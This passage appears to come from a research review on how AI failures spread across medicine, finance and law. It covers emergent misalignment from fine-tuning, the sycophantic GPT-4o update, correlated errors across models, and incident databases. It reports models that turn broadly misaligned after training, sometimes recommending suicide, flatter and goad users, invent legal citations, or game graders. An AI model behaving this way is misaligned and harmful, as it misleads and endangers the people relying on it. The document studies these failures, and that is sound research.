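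A company's training data is more likely to resemble these recipes than a set of uniformly bad advice. If the only bad examples in the data were about one area of law, the model might learn to misbehave only when a prompt was about that area. It could then behave well in medicine and finance, even though the same training method can produce failures in every sector.

### Good behaviour in the wrong context

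Training on good advice can also do harm, because sectors have different standards. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on behaviour that was right in its context. In one experiment, the training examples encouraged researchers to keep and share their data, which helps others check their work. The test questions were about data that should stay private, such as mobile app users' information.

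The models gave misaligned answers to 0.2–2.4% of the privacy questions before training and 11.9–31.2% afterwards. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models to choose animals by sex for breeding, then asked about fairness between men and women. Misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

The damage stayed mostly within the matching context. Privacy training had little effect on answers to gender questions, and the models scored close to zero on the usual test for emergent misalignment. The internal directions linked to the failures were also nearly unrelated between contexts, whereas bad medical and financial advice produced similar directions. Each context has its own failure, although the failures arise in the same way.

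Bakman and colleagues attribute the spread of misalignment between sectors to similarly worded questions. For example, a question about what to do with research data may be worded much like one about customer data. The two questions then produce similar activity inside the model, so training that changes the answer to one also changes the answer to the other. When the researchers reduced this similarity in activity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. They deliberately made their test questions resemble the training questions, so the misalignment rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Paraphrasing the questions lowered the rates, but not to their starting level.

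None of the experiments used medical, financial or legal training data, but the same thing could plausibly happen in those fields. For example, a model fine-tuned on financial compliance might learn to report suspicious conduct to the authorities, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the training examples. But if the model were helping a defence lawyer, the same habit could be a serious breach of confidentiality.

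The remedy also has to fit the context. Adding general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one. Adding just 50 examples of good behaviour on privacy returned the privacy rates to their original level, but a developer would first have to know that privacy was at risk.

### Repairing a model with data from another subject

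Emergent misalignment from bad advice or code seems easier to repair across subjects than context confusion. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 small training steps, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any of their 12 combinations of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero.

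These results meet a version of the transfer test, but the repaired GPT-4o still wrote insecure code more often than a copy repaired with secure code. Training on good advice from another subject may stop the misalignment from spreading but leave much of the original problem in place. A bank that used good medical advice to repair a model would still need to check the model's financial advice.

The repair may also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. The model then behaved well on the standard questions but could still misbehave when the prompt contained code-related cues.

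In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a difference in answer length had distorted their first experiments. In those experiments, about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to repair a model trained on risky advice, and the repaired model then resisted further bad training. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

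### Artificial bad advice and real human mistakes

Most of these experiments used another AI to generate deliberately harmful answers, then trained the model only on those. A hospital or bank that fine-tunes a model is much more likely to have mostly good material with some mistakes.

The share of bad examples needed to cause harm varies. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, too little for the standard test to detect misalignment, so the feature might give an early warning. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed Turner and colleagues' advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and only one of six fine-tuned models showed significant broad misalignment, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, at 18%.

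Training on human mistakes had a different effect from training on artificial ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public repositories, wrong solutions to maths problems and flawed answers from a general question-and-answer collection. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also incoherent. Among the models that stayed reasonably coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned.

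The misalignment that did appear was probably of a different kind. Good human data caused almost as much of it as bad human data, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human answers reduced incoherence and misalignment, so the model may have been reacting more to unfamiliar writing than to the mistakes.

A version of GPT-4o without the usual safety training was more vulnerable. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, sometimes recommending suicide to people who had asked for ordinary help with a problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human data raised that rate to as much as triple, mostly by producing more of the same kinds of answer. A company that starts with a slightly misaligned model could therefore make it worse with harmless training data.

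Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a stronger effect from human data. They trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more, which suggests that bad content written by people can add to the effect. The upvoted answers were presumably mostly good, though, so at least part of the effect must have come from something other than bad advice.

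## One model supplied to many sectors

A failure can also reach several sectors when they all use the same model. One mistake by the model's supplier can affect hospitals, banks and law firms on the same day, even if failures in one subject don't spread to others inside the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it much more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

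OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's usual behaviour tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no pre-launch test tracked sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reaction. That reaction was poor evidence because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the training had rewarded.

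OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them were surely asking about their health, savings or legal disputes. But OpenAI did not report how the update affected advice on those subjects, or whether the update reached businesses that ran GPT-4o in their own products. The episode shows that a defect and its repair can both reach a model's users quickly, but it is weak evidence of harm in all three sectors.

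### What changes when sectors share a model

Suppose three AI systems each give a wrong answer in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.0125% of cases (0.05³). Three copies of one system that always answer alike will all be wrong in 5% of cases, 400 times as many.

Copies of the same model don't always make the same errors, because a model's answers vary between runs. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of such copies had an average correlation of 0.68 on forecasting questions. If two systems have the same error rate p and an error correlation of ρ, both are wrong in p² + ρp(1 − p) of cases (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). With p at 5% and ρ at 0.68, that is about 3.5%, compared with 0.25% for two independent systems and 5% for two identical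 ones.

This arithmetic applies well to a patient who asks three chatbots the same question, or a bank that uses one model to check another. It applies much less well across the three sectors, because a hospital, a bank and a law firm ask the model about different cases and add their own instructions, data and checks. A model could get 5% of medical questions and 5% of legal questions wrong for unrelated reasons.

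A bad update can affect every sector that uses the same model. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of releasing a seriously defective update in any year, and that such an update harms every sector using that supplier's model. The table compares three sectors that use separate, independent suppliers with three that share one.

| Sectors harmed in a year | Three suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|
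| None | 85.7% | 95% |
| One | 13.5% | 0% |
| Two | 0.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Average number harmed | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In this example, sharing a supplier makes bad years rarer but worse, and leaves the average amount of harm unchanged. A single defect may be easier to notice and repair than three separate ones, but until it is repaired there may be no unaffected product to switch to.

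Checks within each sector reduce the risk. If each sector has an independent 50% chance of stopping a defective update, the chance that it harms all three falls from 5% to about 0.6%. That is still 400 times the chance with separate suppliers and the same checks. The checks will help less if they run on the same model.

The same defect can also do more damage in one sector than in another. Models give in to users far more often on personal choices than on easily checked facts, so an update that makes a model more sycophantic might barely affect a bank's tool for finding figures in company filings but make a chatbot for people considering a lawsuit much worse.

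### Do different suppliers' models make the same mistakes?

Buying from several suppliers protects users only if the suppliers' models fail differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

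| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the researchers' regression gives an agreement rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The rate rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas sharing a developer adds only two points. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer adds about seven points and sharing a base architecture about eight. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the accuracy effect, because good models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong.

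Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable, since firms that all judged well would also reject the same people. Borrowers who apply to several banks could face the same problem, because their case also goes to several systems.

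Models show similar agreement on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and the researchers conclude that voting does not help. But the models' average score was only about 75%, so voting did much better than a typical model.

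Manrique and colleagues also found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and inferred that the group knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

In medicine, the evidence comes from very few errors. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, put 100 questions in English and Turkish to models from five companies, which answered 97.7% correctly. On each of the five questions that drew two or more wrong answers, every model that erred chose the same wrong option. By contrast, *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 tended to fail on different questions. The two results are compatible, since models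 may seldom fail on the same question but choose the same wrong answer when they do. The first study had only 23 errors and the second 22, too few to establish whether models tend to make the same mistakes.

In finance, *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "Buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. However, the study did not count "Hold" as a call, and over the whole period 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were "Sell", compared with 1.8% of Claude's. The models therefore probably disagreed more than the "Buy" figures suggest.

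Errors can also coincide because models receive the same bad information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated markets in which AI agents traded a stock. Adding AI traders brought the price closer to the stock's true value. The researchers then gave every trader commentary claiming that the available estimate of that value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, pricing errors grew to between five and seven times the baseline. Each market used copies of a single model, so the experiment does not show how large the errors would have been with a mixture of models. But banks that buy models from different suppliers may still buy the same news feed, and so receive the same bad information.

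Overlapping training data could have a similar effect. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that models trained on one dataset can share a blind spot that only more data will remove. Suppose 1% of patients have an unusual condition, and a dataset describes 100 patients chosen at random. There is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the dataset includes nobody with the condition, in which case every model trained on it may miss such patients. If three companies collect separate datasets of this size, the chance that all three lack such patients is about 5%. Real training sets are far larger, but the same reasoning applies to rarer facts.

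### A forecasting correlation that is hard to interpret

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, and Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one oracle with some noise.

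Spiro's definition of error could produce much of this correlation, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. If two forecasters ignored the questions and independently chose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors would still correlate at 0.80 when half the questions turned out yes. The outcomes would have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts a variance of 0.0625, which gives a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625).

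Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those figures come from the same measure on similar questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias. A study could avoid the problem by comparing how far each model's forecast departs from a good human forecast made at the same time.

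### What counts as independent

Even a sound measure of shared errors needs a baseline for how often unrelated models would fail together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this baseline is a choice that can determine the result. The simplest baseline treats all questions as equally hard, but even unrelated models tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong.

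For example, two models might each get 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones wrong on a test with equal numbers of both. Each is wrong 25% of the time, so the simple standard predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions. But they will both be wrong on 10.25%, which gives an error correlation of 0.21 even if the models have no connection.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) They estimated how difficult each answer option was and how able each model was. The correlations between models shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

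Adjusting for how hard the questions are can also hide real similarity between models, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, a question that all of them missed counted as hard, even if other companies' models found it easy. The correlations among OpenAI's models almost disappeared in that analysis, but grew as the researchers added models from other companies.

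A simpler experiment shows the same problem. Jo and colleagues trained 57 programs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest used two other methods. The random forests should make similar mistakes because they work in much the same way, but their mistakes seemed unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone. The correlation appeared once the researchers added the other programs, because the comparison showed that some people were hard to classify mainly for random forests.

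The right standard depends on the decision. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first needs to know how often both fail, whatever the reason. Someone deciding whether more suppliers would make failures less common needs to know why models fail together, because a new supplier cannot help much with questions that every model gets wrong. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable standards and explaining any differences. They conclude that HuggingFace's models do share some errors, since the models form clusters that match their developers and families. They cannot tell whether the same is true of Helm's models, which may be too similar for anyone to identify what they have in common.

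### Using a second model as a check

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much choosing a checking model from another family helps. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they used a second method to read the activity, the share instead rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

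Their formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If two systems each err 5% of the time, lowering their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint failures from about 2.0% to 1.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 3% cuts joint failures to about 1.1%.

Figures for pairs can also understate the risk that a larger group will fail together. For example, three systems could each be wrong half the time, with the third wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Every pair looks independent, but all three fail together 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected under full independence. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap in mathematics. Sixty-seven models from 21 suppliers all failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

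### Concentration of supply

The risk of failures in several sectors at once also depends on how many customers each supplier has. When the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, assessed AI in finance, it emphasised concentration among model providers and the risk of correlated market behaviour, according to *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026).

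Market shares give a rough idea of the exposure. If three suppliers hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the market in every sector, the chance that a randomly chosen hospital, bank and law firm all use the same supplier is 0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³, or 16%. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 51%. The shares have to be those of the companies that built the underlying models, which may not be the companies that sell the products, as with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal.

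A market or institution can depend heavily on one model even when it uses several. Li and Bandyopadhyay simulated a market with 15 trading agents, five each running small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. When they added explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs, Mistral's share of the orders placed in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although it still ran only a third of the agents. A hospital with three diagnostic models could likewise come to rely on one of them if the other two usually gave no answer in difficult cases.

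## What incident databases show about causes

A defect that harms people in medicine, finance and law should produce similar reports in all three sectors. We can look for these in incident databases, which are public collections of reported harms or near-harms involving AI. They contain thousands of reports, but the reports describe harms far better than causes, and some failures are much more likely than others to be included.

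### How the databases collect and classify incidents

Researchers often use the AI Incident Database (AIID), which covers alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors review it before adding it (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). The database groups all reports about one event into an incident, and the copy studied in that paper had between one and 58 reports per incident. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active are current or former editors, so the contents depend partly on what a few people notice.

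The AIID held 962 incidents in March 2025 and 1,597 in July 2026. This growth doesn't show that failures became more common, because some new entries describe old events, as Atherton (2026) notes in *AI Incident Roundup*. Many entries also have nothing to do with professional advice. In September 2026 the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed five recent incidents. Two involved police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, one involved sexual deepfakes, and one involved a knife attack reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Only the fifth, an error in a patient's medical record, came from medicine, finance or law.

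For each incident, the AIID names the AI's developer, its deployer and the people it allegedly harmed. It also hosts several classification schemes, including one that sorts incidents by type of harm and another, called Goals, Methods and Failures, that lists technical causes and marks each as "known" or "potential". According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the schemes also cover the sector where the AI was in use. A researcher could therefore use them to count causes by sector, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

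The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news outlets. Its definition of an incident covers only actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a pharmacist catches the mistake, the case doesn't meet the OECD's definition but could enter the AIID as a near-harm.

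MIT's AI Incident Tracker reclassifies the AIID's entries. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports and rates 13 types of harm on a five-level scale. The developers say the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they advise treating patterns as indicative because the reports vary in quality.

The tracker also classifies causes, but only by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset built from news, uses the same three distinctions. A chatbot that gives in to a mistaken patient, one that invents a legal precedent, and a model that has learned to game its grader would probably all be labelled as AI-caused, unintentional and after release. The labels therefore can't distinguish between sycophancy,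 unsupported claims and specification gaming.

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format that would add a field for the root cause. The field will help only if someone knows the cause of the incident.

### Studies that coded causes

Two large studies have tried to assign causes to reported incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar database, AIAAIC, all involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The study leaves out the OECD's monitor because no person reviews its entries. Two of the researchers practised on a random 10% of the incidents, labelled the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. The agreed labels don't show how often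 the two differed at first.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, coded all 874 incidents that were in the AIID as of January 2025, including those involving older kinds of AI. They took their categories from interviews with 16 software developers. After two rounds of 50 incidents, the two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, so 0.71 is good agreement, but with a fair number of disagreements.

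Both studies allowed several labels per incident. These were the most common:

| Rank | Li and colleagues, 499 incidents | Gao and colleagues, 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use, 39.7% | Poor reliability or robustness, 50.3% |
| 2 | Problematic data collection or use, 17.2% | Harmful, biased or inappropriate output, 32.4% |
| 3 | Undisclosed or unwelcome use, 16.0% | Irresponsible or unintended use, 30.9% |
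| 4 | Hallucination, 11.2% | Malicious use, 27.7% |

The lists differ partly because the first has many deepfakes and the second includes self-driving cars. Gao and colleagues' largest category is also very broad. It covers a car that runs a red light, and the developers they interviewed also applied it to hallucinations.

Neither list has a category for sycophancy, specification gaming or miscalibration, so the studies can't show how common those causes are. Some incidents might fit such categories if more facts were known. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down. The coders didn't know whether this was the wrong decision, so they assumed the worst and treated it as a serious harm. To decide whether the chatbot was sycophantic, they would also have needed to know what the user wanted to hear.

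Some incidents happen only when more than one thing goes wrong. When lawyers or litigants filed false information from an AI in court, Li and colleagues coded both hallucination and improper use as causes, because the harm required the model to make something up and a person to fail to check it. If the same model made the same mistake in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every dose, there might be no incident to record.

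For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer at Meta classified 20 incidents without seeing the author's labels, and the two agreed on all 20 (kappa = 1.00). With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 14%. The engineer found some cases hard to place, including two that involved invented legal advice or citations. Each of these fit two classes, hallucination by its mechanism and legal liability by its consequence. A scheme that mixes causes with consequences can put the same kind of failure in different classes depending on the sector, since an invented source can lead to a sanction in court or a wrong treatment in a clinic.

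Engineers' records contain better evidence of causes. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) collected 150 incidents with documented root causes from open-source projects and companies. Of these, 31 began in the part of the system that generates text, while 38 began in retrieval, the step that finds documents for the model to use. A false statement in a medical or legal answer may therefore come from a faulty search rather than the model. However, the study included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, so it probably overstates how common faults outside the model are in an ordinary chatbot.

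### The missing table of causes by sector

Neither of the two large studies breaks down causes by sector. Comparing medicine, finance and law would require coders to classify the causes of incidents in all three sectors, applying the same definitions to every incident.

News reports seldom contain enough detail to fill in such a table. The medical incident on the AIID's home page involved an AI scribe, software that listens to appointments and writes notes. It added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's record. The news report says both that such software sometimes mishears and that the scribe made the claim up. If it misheard, the cause was a speech recognition error, which has little in common with inventing a legal precedent. If it added the claim while summarising an accurate transcript, the two failures could well have the same cause.

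A coder would need the full conversation to identify sycophancy and, ideally, a chance to ask the model the same question without the user's opinion. The coder would need to know how the developer trained the model to identify specification gaming. Companies rarely volunteer such information. The AIID began tagging public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had such a response.

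Proper investigations can find much more. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. The study identified 24 separate sources of risk, which was possible because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their reports. Most incidents in the AIID have had no such investigation.

Even a complete table would amount only to a pattern test, the weakest of the four tests of a shared cause.

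### Why counts by sector mislead

Suppose AI systems fail 50 times in each of two sectors, in the same way. If 80% of the failures in the first sector and 4% in the second reach a database, it will list 40 from the first and two from the second, and the first will look 20 times as dangerous. If failures in the second sector doubled, its count would rise only from two to four. Dividing each count by its reporting rate would recover the true figures, but nobody knows the reporting rates.

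Uneven reporting can also hide a cause. Suppose 25 of the first sector's 50 failures are invented sources and the other 25 are cases of sycophancy. If 80% of the invented sources become public but only 4% of the sycophancy cases do, the database will show 20 invented sources and one case of sycophancy. A reader might conclude that sycophancy is rare in that sector, even though it is as common as invented sources.

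Li and colleagues expect this kind of bias in their own data. Sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonations, probably get too much coverage. People who use AI at work without permission have good reason to hide it. Harms that build up slowly are probably missing too, because the databases define an incident as a single event.

The databases also don't record the number of conversations, so their counts don't show how often people use AI successfully. Ten reported medical failures could come from a thousand conversations or a million.

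Incident totals also depend on whether repeated failures of one model count as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. A database could reasonably count OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o as one incident, however many people it affected. If it counts each court decision about an invented citation separately, law will have thousands of incidents from what may be a single fault.

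### Invented citations in court

Law has an unusually good public record of one failure, AI inventing cases that lawyers then cite in court. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake.

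It did not. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented content, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. These are its totals on three dates:

| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
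| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.2 |

The first total comes from Willison (2025), who counted 12 countries. The second comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which reports that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The third comes from the software vendor Vaquill, which places 1,492 of the cases in the United States.

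Better record-keeping alone can't explain such a large increase, but the increase doesn't show that models invent citations more often. More people now use AI to write court documents, and judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for. The total also depends on what the compiler includes. Charlotin's database lists court decisions, while a UK tracker, which reached 100 cases in October 2026, includes both suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

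Charlotin records who used the AI, which tool they used, what kind of false content it produced and what the court did about it. For example, the entry for a UK tribunal case from November 2025 lists one fabricated case and four real ones that the lawyer's document misrepresented. It doesn't name the tool, and it lists the use of AI only as implied. Fan and colleagues drew much the same distinction between fabrication and misrepresentation, which is useful but describes the error and not its cause.

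Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre at Stanford Law School, analysed 114 cases and found that the great majority of the lawyers involved worked alone or in small firms. One explanation is that people with less money rely more on AI. Another is that large firms have staff who check citations before filing, so the same error by the same model never reaches a judge. Reporting rates can therefore vary within a sector as well as between sectors.

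Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch. A judge or an opposing lawyer can look up the case, the opponent has a strong motive to do so, and the court often publishes what it finds. Few people check a chatbot's medical advice this way. A patient who follows bad advice may recover anyway, or may get worse and blame the illness, and an investor who loses money on bad advice may blame the market. Law's long list of incidents is therefore weak evidence that AI is less reliable in law than in medicine. In HalluHard's tests, the models made more unsupported claims about medical guidelines than about legal cases.

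Courts don't catch every kind of legal failure, either. Hicks points out that AI can also produce arguments that hurt the client without anyone noticing. An opponent will expose a fake case but has no reason to point out that the other side has chosen a losing argument. If a model accepts a client's mistaken theory, as some did in DLawBench, the client may lose and nobody will report an AI incident. Law, the best-documented sector, therefore has good records of invented sources but probably very poor records of sycophancy.

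### Incidents in company securities filings

Companies seldom identify their own AI failures in the reports they file for investors. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured this in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They searched the 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 for those involving a publicly traded US company. They excluded 1,082, mostly because the AIID named no identifiable organisation, they could not match the organisation confidently, or the company was private. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies.

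For each incident, they searched the company's annual and quarterly reports and its notices of major events over the next 12 months.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

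The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases.

A second coder checked 68 of the incidents and agreed on 85.3%, with a kappa of 0.73. The coders disagreed about all three cases in the "legal consequence" group, and the researchers moved one to the first group after review. They also read every relevant filing for 40 randomly chosen incidents where they had found no specific disclosure, and confirmed that they had not missed any. The exact split between the first two groups is uncertain, but specific disclosure was clearly rare.

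The incidents that appeared in the filings usually had large financial effects or had led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million from closing its algorithm-assisted home-buying business, and General Motors reported $478 million in costs from restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared in the filings, even as a related lawsuit.

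This doesn't mean the companies broke the law. Securities filings are for information that matters to investors, and a chatbot's mistake may have no noticeable effect on a large company's profits. But the result shows that filings can't fill the gaps in news coverage. An incident had to reach the news before Chincholikar and Chawla could look for it in filings, and it usually appeared there only if it had a financial or legal consequence.

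The study also contains little about medicine, finance or law. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. None of the ten companies with the most incidents is a bank, and only UnitedHealth is in healthcare. UnitedHealth had three incidents, and its filings identified none of them. The researchers later found that one of the 307 incidents dated from before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

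### Failures that users do not notice

Conversation logs avoid some of these problems because they include conversations that nobody complained about. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

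The researchers counted a failure as visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the model or repeating the request, and as invisible if the user gave no sign of a problem. Of the 62,557 conversations in which they found a failure, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones and 9% had both. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss most of the failures.

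In one common type of invisible failure, the model gives a wrong answer in completely confident wording and the user accepts it. An incident database is very unlikely to record such a case unless the user discovers the mistake later. In another common type, the model answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked, and the difference goes unmentioned.

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers defined and detected failure. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The most common type, which the researchers call the walkaway, is a conversation that ends without solving the user's problem, though some of those users may have got what they wanted and left.

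AI models did the labelling, and their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of conversations when they read the transcripts directly, with a kappa of 0.62. In the final method, three models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "user expresses frustration", and the two labellers then saw only a short report of those tags. Agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.84. Some increase was almost inevitable because both labellers were now reading the same short report. If the tags were wrong, both labellers could agree on the wrong label.

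Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% with the original answers to less than 10%, which is good evidence of progress, though one of the newer models, Opus 4.6, also did the labelling. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this finding is much weaker. No user ever saw the new answers, so nobody could object to a bad one, and nearly every failure was bound to count as invisible.

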